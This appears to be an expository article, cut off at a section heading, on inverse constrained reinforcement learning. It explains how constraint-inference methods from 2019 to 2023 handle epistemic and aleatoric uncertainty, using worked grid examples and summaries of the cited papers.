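# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when inferring constraints from demonstrations

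## Inferring constraints, and two reasons to be unsure of them

Constraint inference means working out what an agent must not do by watching others who already respect the rules. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. It is often easy to write down the reward but hard to write down the limits on how to collect it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who want to arrive soon but also keep to an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap, both of which shift with traffic, weather and social norms. Such limits can be inferred from recorded drives by looking at what drivers avoid doing even when it would save them time.

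A learner that infers limits this way can be unsure of them because it has seen too few demonstrations. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and suitable further demonstrations would reduce it, so the learner needs to collect more data or act cautiously until it has more. The learner can also be unsure because the world and the demonstrators are partly random. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it remains however many demonstrations the learner sees, so the learner's plan needs to leave a margin for bad luck.

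### Decision processes and their constraints

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a distribution of starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and following it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

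A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\varepsilon$. The planner now solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting states, transitions and the policy's own random choices. A common way to solve it is to put a price on each unit of cost and to raise the price for as long as the policy overspends.

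A constraint is hard if its budget is zero, which means the policy may never visit a state-action pair that carries a cost. A budget above zero makes the constraint soft. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and consider only hard constraints, reasoning that safety rules and physical limits are often hard. As an example of a soft constraint, if entering a certain cell costs 1, at most once per run and without discounting, a budget of 0.05 allows the policy to enter the cell in one run out of twenty. Because the budget applies to the mean, a policy that costs 1 in every run and a policy that costs 100 in one run out of a hundred satisfy the same budgets. Some methods therefore train a distributional cost critic, which predicts the whole distribution of accumulated cost.

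Instead of inferring a constraint, one could learn a penalty to subtract from the reward, but a penalty transfers differently to new tasks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A short route through some state earns a reward of 10 and a longer route around it earns 9, yet the demonstrators always take the longer one. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this, since the penalty lowers the short route's reward to 8.5. If the longer route earns only 8 in a new environment, a planner with the penalty takes the short route, while a planner with the ban still goes around.

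### The inference loop

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) assumes the reward is known and looks for the constraint that explains a set of demonstrations. Many combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same behaviour, and fixing the reward rules out a large share of them. The method alternates between planning under the current constraint and revising the constraint.

As an example, consider a learner watching demonstrators cross a grid with three rows and five columns. The start is at the left end of the middle row, and the goal is at the right end. Every move slightly reduces the reward. The demonstrators know that the middle and bottom cells of the third column are off limits, but the learner does not. The demonstrators take the shortest permitted routes, which are six moves long and all cross the third column at the top. Some demonstrators move up in the first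 column and others in the second, and they come down in the fourth or fifth.

The learner starts with no constraints, so its planner goes straight along the middle row in four moves. The demonstrators have entered every cell on that line except the centre one, so the learner forbids the centre cell and plans again. The planner now uses two six-move detours, one above and one below, but the demonstrators only ever go above, so the learner forbids a cell on the lower route. The planner then takes only the upper route, as the demonstrators do, and the loop stops.

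A list of forbidden cells works for a grid but not for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that assigns each state-action pair a feasibility between 0 and 1, and set the cost to one minus the feasibility. Each update raises the feasibility of what the demonstrators did and lowers the feasibility of what the planner did, so the changes cancel when the two sets of trajectories match. The update rule comes from a maximum-entropy likelihood, in which trajectories with higher reward are exponentially more probable. This rule alone could forbid everything the demonstrators did not do, so Anwar and colleagues added a term that pushes feasibility towards 1, which favours the smallest constraint that explains the data.

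An inferred constraint can only be checked against the true one, and nobody knows the true constraint for human drivers. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues avoids this problem by adding a constraint to a simulated task, training a demonstrator that respects it, and hiding the constraint from the learner. The learned policy is then scored on two measures. The violation rate is the share of its trajectories that break the true constraint, and the feasible reward is the reward it collects before its first violation.

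### Randomness and missing observations

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction with two examples. Even the best model of a fair coin can give only probabilities for heads and tails. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many demonstrations the learner collects. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but could look it up in a dictionary. This is epistemic uncertainty, which suitable further information would reduce.

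Suppose a larger grid has one cell that no demonstrator came near and another that demonstrators passed beside 400 times and entered 20 times. The learner has good reason to be unsure about both. It has no evidence about the first cell, which in the grid version of the loop stays permitted by default unless the planner starts to use it. For the second, it can estimate the rate of entry fairly well, at about 5%, and another 400 passes would barely change that estimate, but it still cannot predict whether the next demonstrator will enter.

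The 20 entries could have several causes. Transition noise, meaning randomness in where an action leads, might have pushed demonstrators sideways into a cell they were trying to avoid. Demonstrator noise, meaning randomness in which action they choose, includes mistakes. If the data record actions as well as states, the learner can often distinguish being pushed into the cell from choosing to enter it. It is harder to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate entry under a soft constraint that allows a few. The cost itself may also be random, as when crossing a road is harmless on most days. All of these count as aleatoric. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) traces the randomness to the starting state, the policy and the transitions, and notes that it accumulates over a trajectory.

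Epistemic uncertainty comes from having few demonstrations and from unvisited regions. The training set in ICRL contains the planner's own trajectories as well as the demonstrations, so the relevant gap is the state-action pairs that appear in neither. A planner that is still exploring will eventually reach some of these pairs, and the constraint model must then assign a cost to something unlike anything in its training data.

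### Measuring the two parts

Two formulas dominate the attempts to put numbers on this distinction. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out both side by side. Let $x$ be the situation, $y$ the outcome to predict, and $\theta$ the unknown parameters of the model. The learner does not settle on one value of $\theta$ but keeps a posterior, a set of probabilities over the possible values given the data. The law of total variance then gives

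$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\theta]\big).$$

The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the variance of the outcomes under each candidate $\theta$, averaged over all candidates. The epistemic part is the variance of the mean outcome across candidates, so it is zero if every candidate predicts the same mean.

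The other formula replaces variance with entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, which is zero for a certain outcome and $\log 2$, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms, for a fair coin:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x).$$

Here the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual candidates' predictions. The remainder, $I(y;\theta \mid x)$, is the mutual information between outcome and parameters, which measures how much the learner would learn about $\theta$, on average, from seeing the outcome. In practice, a program estimates it with a handful of models by subtracting the average of their separate entropies from the entropy of their averaged prediction. Xu and Liu score a trajectory this way, with its feasibility as the outcome.

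For a yes-or-no outcome with unknown probability $\theta$, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the aleatoric part of the variance as the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ and the epistemic part as the variance of $\theta$. Here $\theta$ is the chance that the next passing demonstrator enters the cell, and the prior is flat, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. This gives the following values for the two cells.

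| | Never approached | Passed 400 times, entered 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of entry | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Total variance | 0.250 | 0.0495 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.167 | 0.0494 |
| Epistemic part | 0.083 | 0.0001 |
| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.205 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.500 | 0.204 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.193 | 0.001 |

Epistemic variance is nearly 700 times larger for the unapproached cell, as it should be. But in the same column, two thirds of that cell's variance is aleatoric, although nobody has observed anything there. The figure comes from the flat prior, which includes many candidates with intermediate entry rates. Four hundred passes without an entry would cut this supposedly irreducible part from 0.167 to about 0.0025. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the general point that, with finite data, the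 terms of the entropy formula only estimate what further data would and would not remove, and can be far off. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale et al., 2022) goes further and questions whether the total should be split into a sum of two parts at all.

Variance and entropy can also give different answers about how much uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose that two models of a route are equally probable. Under one the route always costs 5, and under the other it costs 0 or 10 with equal chance. Both predict a mean of 5, so the epistemic variance is zero and the entire variance of 12.5 counts as aleatoric. The mutual information is $\log 2$, the maximum for two models, because a single trip would reveal which model is right. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that variance summarises uncertainty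 through second moments alone. This matters for constraints, where a planner may care much more about the chance of a cost of 10 than about the mean. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive both formulas from a single decomposition, in which squared error gives variance and logarithmic loss gives entropy, so on this account the choice between them depends on which errors matter.

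Despite these doubts, separating the two kinds of uncertainty can help when noise and ignorance lie in different regions. Depeweg and colleagues let a program choose its own training data over 150 rounds, picking the points with either the highest mutual information or the highest total entropy. On a simulated task with irregular random motion, the test log-likelihood was 1.18 with mutual information and 0.57 with total entropy (higher is better). On a regression problem where the noise varied from place to place, the scores were −1.79 and −1.92. On a third problem they were almost the same, −2.04 and −2.06. Depeweg and colleagues attribute this to total and epistemic uncertainty rising in the same places, which led both rules to pick similar points.

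### Ambiguity that more of the same data leaves in place

In the small grid, the learner had to forbid some cell on the lower route. The cell actually forbidden was the bottom cell of the third column, but forbidding the bottom cell of the second or fourth column would also block that route. Demonstrators who always take a shortest permitted route from the same start to the same goal never enter any of these three cells, so the learner can't tell which one is forbidden, however many such demonstrations it sees. Liu and colleagues call ICRL ill-posed for this reason in their survey. Preferring the smallest constraint does not help here, since each candidate is one cell.

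This doubt is epistemic rather than aleatoric, because the forbidden cell's location is fixed and anyone with the map would know it. Unlike textbook epistemic uncertainty, it does not shrink with more data of the same kind, but it would shrink with different data. If demonstrators had to travel from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, some of them would pass through the bottom cells of the second and fourth columns on the way to and from the upper detour, which would show that neither cell is forbidden. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) builds on this idea with a method that chooses new start and goal conditions so that the resulting demonstrations are informative about the constraint.

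Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, formalizes the problem with two locations and a hidden fair coin, flipped once. All training data come from the first location, where labels are random and independent of the coin. The label at the second location equals the coin. The mutual information between the coin and that label stays at $\log 2$ after any number of training examples, but a single observation at the second location removes it. Young concludes that one cannot both measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and define it as the part that vanishes with more training data, because the two contradict each other in this case. He proposes dividing uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more samples from the same source reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only a change of source reduces.

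In a noisy version where labels at the second location are wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information is 0.368 and stays there even with unlimited data from the first location. Ten labels from the second location bring it below 0.007. Young also shows that when a small fraction of ordinary data comes from the informative location, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. A learner with a few hundred runs can therefore hardly distinguish a region that demonstrators cross once in ten thousand runs from one that is closed.

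Alamri and colleagues describe a field divided between researchers who think the two-way distinction cannot express what people want it to and others who defend it and blame particular mathematical frameworks. Whichever side is right, a constraint learner that requests more demonstrations of the same task whenever its epistemic score is high may keep requesting them forever. The dynamics of the training environment can create a similar ambiguity, because a learned constraint may fit the demonstrations only because of how actions played out there.

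What counts as noise also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that a die roll is random only for a model that does not track the throw in microscopic detail. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which two overlapping classes of data points become separable once the learner records a second feature. They add that a richer description lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, since the larger model needs more data to fit. Suppose that, in the cell with 20 entries in 400 passes, all 20 entries happened at night and the other 380 passes happened by day. In a model that ignores the time of day, demonstrators enter at random 5% of the time. In a model that includes the hour, the data fit a rule with no randomness, closed by day and open at night, but the night half of that rule rests on 20 observations instead of 400.

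## Noisy demonstrations and random dynamics, 2019 to 2023

Early likelihood-based methods assumed that demonstrators might collect reward imperfectly, for example by taking a needlessly long route, but never violated constraints. A single step into a forbidden cell, even an accidental one, therefore counted as proof that the cell was allowed. Between 2019 and 2023 researchers loosened this assumption, first by judging demonstrators on the actions they chose instead of the states they reached, and then by requiring constraints to hold only on average.

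### Removing the most probability

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model demonstrators as picking whole trajectories at random, with a preference for high reward. Let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, and let the indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ be 1 if $\tau$ respects the constraints $C$ and 0 if it breaks any of them. The probability of a trajectory is then

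$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau'),$$

where $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying all rewards by a large number describes a nearly perfect demonstrator, and multiplying them by a number close to zero describes a nearly random one. This is the model's only allowance for demonstrator noise, and it covers only the choice among permitted trajectories.

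The likelihood of $N$ independent demonstrations is a product of $N$ such terms. If $C$ rules out even one demonstration, its indicator is 0 and so is the product. If $C$ rules out none of them, the numerators do not depend on $C$ and the likelihood is proportional to $1/Z(C)^N$, so the learner should make $Z(C)$ as small as possible. Each trajectory that $C$ rules out lowers $Z(C)$ by $e^{R(\tau)}$, which is proportional to the trajectory's probability before the constraint. The best constraint therefore removes the most probability mass without ruling out any demonstration.

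Suppose that, in the earlier grid with three rows and five columns, each move costs 1 and a run may last at most six moves. Without constraints, there are 32 possible routes. The straight route has weight $e^{-4}$, and the other 31 take six moves and have weight $e^{-6}$ each. Forbidding a cell removes every route through it.

| Forbidden cell | Probability removed | Fits the demonstrations | Still fits after one run through the centre |
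|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row, second column | 84% | No, some demonstrators enter it | No |
| Centre | 79% | Yes | No |
| Bottom row, third column | 23% | Yes | Yes |
| Top row, third column | 23% | No, all demonstrators cross it | No |

The learner picks the centre cell, which makes each demonstrated route 4.8 times as probable. Eight routes remain, four above the centre and four below. In the next round, picking any of the three middle cells in the bottom row removes half of them.

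If one of twenty demonstrators crosses the centre by mistake, the likelihood of the true constraint falls to zero, whatever the other nineteen did. The learner's best remaining choice is the bottom cell of the third column, and with only that cell closed, 86% of runs would be expected to cross the centre under its model. Scobee and Sastry state that the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly. More data make the problem worse. If each run has a 1% chance of an accidental violation, the chance of at least one violation is 18% in 20 runs and 87% in 200.

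To avoid forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do, Scobee and Sastry forbid one state, action or feature at a time and stop when another constraint barely improves the match between predicted and observed trajectories. After two steps, this greedy search removes at least 75% as much probability as the best pair of constraints would, and after any number of steps it removes at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size. They tested it on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares, using a reward learned from people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm found only part of the obstacle and wrongly marked three free squares as forbidden. In a simulated grid, fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold gave a close fit but many false constraints, an epistemic error that the method has no way to report.

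### From lists to neural networks

Anwar and colleagues kept the same likelihood but replaced the indicator with a learned feasibility $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, the product of the feasibilities along a trajectory. The gradient of the average log-likelihood becomes

$$\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}\, g \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\pi_\theta}\, g, \qquad g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau),$$

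where the first mean is over the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ and the second is over runs of $\pi_\theta$, the planner's policy under the current constraint. Sampled runs of the planner estimate the second term, so the learner need not list all trajectories or know the transition probabilities. This made the approach usable on a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions, which had to infer that it may not walk backwards past a certain point. The learned constraint also worked for a robot of a different shape and for a version of the first robot with two disabled legs.

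Because the network's output never reaches zero, one violation no longer makes the likelihood zero. It can still lower the likelihood sharply, since $\log \zeta_\theta$ falls without limit as feasibility approaches zero, and the gradient is largest where feasibility is lowest. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they still assume that actions have deterministic outcomes and that constraints are hard.

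### Why transition noise breaks the likelihood

With random transitions, a trajectory depends on both the demonstrator's choices and the world's behaviour. A tempting repair is to multiply each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities, which gives

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(R(\tau) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why this fails. An improbable transition lowers the exponent by a fixed amount, and a large enough reward offsets it, as though the demonstrator could choose the outcome of a random transition.

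In their example, an agent can reach a goal by a safe detour or try a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a bad state. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100. Without discounting, the detour has weight $e$, the successful shortcut $e/2$, and the failed shortcut almost zero. The formula therefore predicts the detour in two thirds of runs, a successful shortcut in one third, and a failed shortcut almost never. No demonstrator can behave like this, because a shortcut that succeeds in a third of all runs must also fail in another third.

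A constraint learner with this likelihood would infer a rule where there is only a safety margin. Real demonstrators avoid the shortcut because its expected reward is −49.5, but the learner's model predicts the shortcut in a third of runs. Because it appears in none, forbidding it raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The same error arises in later methods when a learned constraint captures effects of the dynamics.

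The remedy is to change which randomness the model maximizes. The entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the randomness in the policy and the randomness in the transitions, so maximizing it favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second part "bonus entropy". Causal entropy leaves it out and counts only the randomness of each action given what the demonstrator knew at the time. With $\Phi_C(s,a)$ equal to 1 for permitted actions and 0 for others, the resulting policy is

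$$\pi_{C,t}(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}\,\Phi_C(s,a),$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a:\,\Phi_C(s,a)=1} e^{Q_t(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q_t$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, and $V_t$ is a smoothed maximum of $Q_t$ over the permitted actions. A program computes both backwards from the last time step. In the shortcut example, $Q$ is 1 for the detour and −49.5 for the shortcut, so the predicted probability of trying the shortcut is about $10^{-22}$, and forbidding it barely improves the fit to the demonstrations. If transitions are deterministic and runs begin in a fixed state, the causal-entropy model reduces to the maximum-entropy one.

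### A tolerance for risk

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, brought causal entropy into constraint inference. They also had to redefine what it means to respect a constraint, since on a slippery floor nobody can guarantee to stay out of a neighbouring cell. Their answer is a chance constraint. An action is permitted if, for every forbidden state $x$,

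$$p(x \mid s_t, a_t) \le \psi(x).$$

A tolerance $\psi(x)$ of 0 bans any action that could lead to $x$, and a tolerance of 1 bans nothing. The limit applies to each step separately, so a demonstrator who takes 100 steps beside $x$, each with a 1.4% chance of slipping into it, respects a tolerance of 0.014 but has a 76% chance of entering $x$ at least once.

To choose a constraint, the algorithm scores all the candidates in a single backward pass, comparing $V_0$ at the starting state with and without each one. Among the candidates that permit every demonstrated action, the one that lowers $V_0$ the most makes the demonstrations most likely. Choosing it is the causal counterpart of removing the most probability mass.

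Lowering the tolerance for a state can only raise the likelihood or leave it unchanged, as long as every demonstrated action stays permitted. McPherson and colleagues therefore set the tolerance to the lowest value that the demonstrations allow:

$$\hat\psi(x) = \max\Big\{ \max_{(s,a)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} p(x \mid s,a),\; \Psi(x) \Big\}, \qquad \Psi(x) = \max_{s}\, \min_{a}\, p(x \mid s,a).$$

The first term is the largest risk of entering $x$ that any demonstrator in the data set $\mathcal{D}$ chose to take. The floor $\Psi(x)$ is based on the least risky action in each state from which $x$ can be reached in one step. It keeps the tolerance high enough that each such state has at least one action that meets the limit for $x$.

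Under this rule, an unlucky slip no longer rules out a constraint. Suppose an agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and in each of the seven other compass directions with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014. A demonstrator who walks past a hole contributes 0.014 to the maximum whether or not they slip in, because the formula uses the risk of the action rather than its outcome. The hole stays on the list of constraints, with a tolerance of 0.014.

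Scobee and Sastry had sketched a different treatment in an appendix. They assumed that whoever selected the demonstrations had left out every run in which a slip violated a constraint, and they rescaled the transition probabilities to match. McPherson and colleagues' method can use unfiltered data, but it requires the transition probabilities and a record of which actions the demonstrator took.

Demonstrator noise remains a problem. Someone who steers straight at the hole by mistake contributes 0.9, and a tolerance of 0.9 permits every action on this floor, so this single mistake removes a true constraint, just as one accidental entry did in 2019. Bayesian methods from the same period avoid this by giving violations a small probability instead of zero.

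The test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid with these slip probabilities. The demonstrator minimized distance, with some randomness in its choices, and the tolerance was 0.25 for all true and candidate constraints. McPherson and colleagues write that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step. They add in a figure caption that it missed constraints outside the area the demonstrators had covered, and that the sixth constraint it chose, on the edge of that area, was false. The gain in likelihood dropped off after the fourth step, so a learner that did not know the true constraints would have had little reason to stop at exactly five steps. McPherson and colleagues tested one synthetic data set and give no error rates over repeated draws.

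### What the estimated tolerance mixes together

The tolerance was the same known number throughout, so the test does not measure how well the rule for $\hat\psi$ recovers a demonstrator's attitude to risk. The estimate from the formula depends on how much data the learner has as well as on that attitude.

The first term is a maximum over observed choices, so it can only rise as data arrive. Suppose demonstrators accept a 20% risk of entering some cell, but do so in only one run out of fifty. The probability of seeing no such choice is 67% with twenty demonstrations and 2% with two hundred. Until one appears, the estimate is too low, and a planner that uses it will be too cautious. The shortfall is epistemic, but the learner outputs the low estimate as the demonstrators' tolerance for aleatoric risk, with no margin of error.

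The floor hides the difference further. On the slippery grid, every action next to a cell has at least a 0.014 chance of entering it, so $\Psi(x)$ is 0.014. A cell that no demonstrator approached and a cell that demonstrators passed 400 times without steering into it therefore both get an estimate of 0.014, although the learner has far more evidence about how demonstrators treat the second cell.

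Even unlimited demonstrations on this floor would not determine the demonstrator's risk tolerance. From a neighbouring cell, an agent can take a 0.014 risk by moving in another direction or a 0.9 risk by heading straight in, but no risk in between. Demonstrators with tolerances of 0.02, 0.25 and 0.85 therefore have the same permitted actions, and the rule resolves this ambiguity by always choosing the strictest value.

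The choice of tolerance matters once the planner moves to a different floor. If the chance of slipping there is 0.7, the planner moves in the intended direction with probability 0.3 and in each unintended direction with probability 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.25, it may walk beside the forbidden cell but not into it. With a tolerance of 0.014, it must also avoid all the neighbouring cells, which could rule out a corridor that the demonstrators would have used. Demonstrations on floors with several different slip rates would narrow the range of possible tolerances.

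### Continuous spaces and limits on the average

The running time of McPherson and colleagues' algorithm grows with the cube of the number of states, which rules out continuous spaces. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combined causal entropy with a learned cost that neural networks can represent. Their planner maximizes reward plus causal entropy while trying to match the demonstrators on a set of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as how often they visit certain states. The price vector $\lambda$ on these features acts as the cost, so that

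$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

A second network learns the features. After each round of planning, the learner raises the penalty on features that occur more often in the planner's runs than in the demonstrations, and lowers it, though never below zero, on those that occur less often. The planner and the demonstrators both slip, so accidental visits that are equally frequent in both sets of runs cancel out.

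Baert and colleagues tested this on a grid where, with a set probability, the environment ignores the agent's action and moves it to a random neighbouring cell. As this probability rose, their method's reward fell a little and its violations rose slightly. Two methods based on ordinary maximum entropy, including Anwar and colleagues' method, did comparably well when there was little randomness but failed when there was more. Baert and colleagues attribute the gap to causal entropy, but the methods also differ in how they represent the cost, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of causal entropy.

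These experiments still set the cost budget to zero. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, argue that hard constraints are inadequate in random environments, where an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. They therefore infer soft constraints, with a budget above zero. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) had already adapted causal entropy to soft constraints, but it treated the learned cost as a penalty on the reward instead of counting it against a budget.

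The method of Gaurav and colleagues alternates between two optimizations. The first finds the best policy whose average cost stays within a threshold $\beta$. The second adjusts the cost function to raise the cost of the policies found so far as much as possible, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within $\beta$. Because the limit applies to the average, an occasional violation by the demonstrators does not rule out a constraint. An idealized version, which raises the cost of the lowest-cost policy found so far, ends with a policy that behaves like the demonstrators', provided that no other policy earns the same reward. The practical version raises a weighted average of the policies' costs and has no such guarantee.

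Gaurav and colleagues measured how closely the learned constraint matched the true one on a seven-by-seven grid. The mean squared error was 0.08 without slips, 0.02 with a slip probability of 0.1, 0.03 with 0.3, and 0.08 again with 0.5. They attribute the initial improvement to slips leading agents to visit more states, and the later decline to noisier demonstrations. On this reading, a little transition noise reduced epistemic uncertainty because the demonstrations covered more states, even as it added aleatoric uncertainty. But a score of how far the learned policy's visits differed from the demonstrators' rose from 0.36 without slips to 0.45, 1.13 and 1.29 at the same three slip probabilities.

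The user of this method decides in advance how much violation to allow by fixing the threshold $\beta$. Multiplying the cost and the threshold by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged, so fixing the threshold doesn't limit which constraints can be learned if the cost can take any value. In the experiments, however, the network's cost lies between 0 and 1, and raising $\beta$ from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 made the learned function mark more state-action pairs as costly. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if demonstrators make systematic mistakes, the method will learn a different constraint, under which those mistakes are optimal.

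The learner also treats the demonstrators' average cost in the data as their true average. If demonstrators enter the cell in one of twenty runs, the average exactly meets the earlier budget of 0.05, so the constraint fits the data. But the 95% confidence interval for the true entry rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

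## Posteriors for scarce demonstrations, 2020 to 2023

A learner that outputs a single constraint doesn't show whether it inferred that constraint from twenty demonstrations or twenty thousand. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups replaced the single constraint with a posterior over constraints, whose width shows how uncertain the learner still is about which constraint is correct.

The earlier likelihoods already implied a posterior, because by Bayes' rule the probability of a constraint given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it. Scobee and Sastry assumed a uniform prior, so their best constraint is the one with the highest posterior probability. They did not use the posterior probabilities of the other constraints.

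Those other values matter in the small grid, where the demonstrations cannot show which of the three middle cells in the bottom row is forbidden. If the learner assumes that exactly one of them is, each has a probability of one third. If it instead gives all eight combinations of open and forbidden cells the same prior probability, the seven with at least one forbidden cell fit the demonstrations equally well, and each cell is forbidden in four of them. The eighth, with all three cells open, makes each demonstration half as probable, so its posterior probability soon approaches zero and the probability that each cell is forbidden settles at 4/7, or 57%. More demonstrations of the same trip don't change either result, so the prior alone determines the width of the posterior here.

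### Every constraint that fits

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, compute a posterior for robots whose actions have deterministic outcomes. They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. If a recorded path bends where a straight line would be better, a constraint must be blocking the straight line. Chou and colleagues describe the forbidden region as a union of boxes with unknown parameters $\theta$, such as the positions of the edges, and turn local optimality into a set of conditions on $\theta$. A program finds the largest block of parameter values that meets the conditions, removes it, and repeats until none are left. They prove that, for unions of boxes, this search ends in finite time and covers the whole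 set $\mathcal{F}$ of parameters that meet the conditions.

The likelihood is all or nothing. It is the same for every $\theta$ under which the demonstrations are locally optimal and zero for every other $\theta$, which gives the belief

$$b(\theta) = \begin{cases} p(\theta)\,/\int_{\mathcal{F}} p(\theta')\,d\theta' & \text{if } \theta \in \mathcal{F},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The spread of this belief is purely epistemic. The model has no transition noise, and it accounts for demonstrator noise only by allowing paths slightly worse than optimal. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, a single demonstration that passes through a real obstacle permanently rules out the true constraint.

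The planner then optimizes its objective over trajectories that are safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under the belief. This resembles the chance constraint of McPherson and colleagues, but here the probability comes from not knowing the constraint rather than from random outcomes. Suppose the top of an obstacle is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4 metres, and a drone plans to fly over at 3.8 metres. The plan is safe with probability 0.9. If a hundred drones fly it past this one obstacle, either all of them collide or none does, whereas on a floor with a 10% chance of slipping, about ten walkers in a hundred would slip. A collision would narrow the obstacle's height to between 3.8 and 4 metres, but one slip does not help predict the next if the slip rate is already known.

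Chou and colleagues use this by updating the belief from sensor readings during the run and replanning. In one simulation, after a single demonstration, a quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. No plan could satisfy every possible constraint within the time limit. Their method averaged 0.54 violations, compared with 1.30 for a planner that sampled possible constraints and enforced as many as it could, and 9.10 for an optimistic planner that avoided only what was certainly forbidden. In a maze with five uncertain obstacles, their method's average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that required guaranteed safety and 5.51 for an optimistic one. Both tests drew the true constraints at random from the belief itself, so the results show how much a planner gains from a correct belief but can't establish whether the belief is correct.

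A test with a robot arm shows one way the belief can be wrong. The robot assumed that a single box described the forbidden region around a storage shelf, but its arm hit a second box that the model did not include. No single box fitted both the demonstrations and the collision, so the consistent set was empty. The program then added another box, which raised the number of parameters from 6 to 12. Before the collision, the belief had covered only the uncertainty about one box, so its width did not reflect the possibility of a second.

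### Allowing for mistakes

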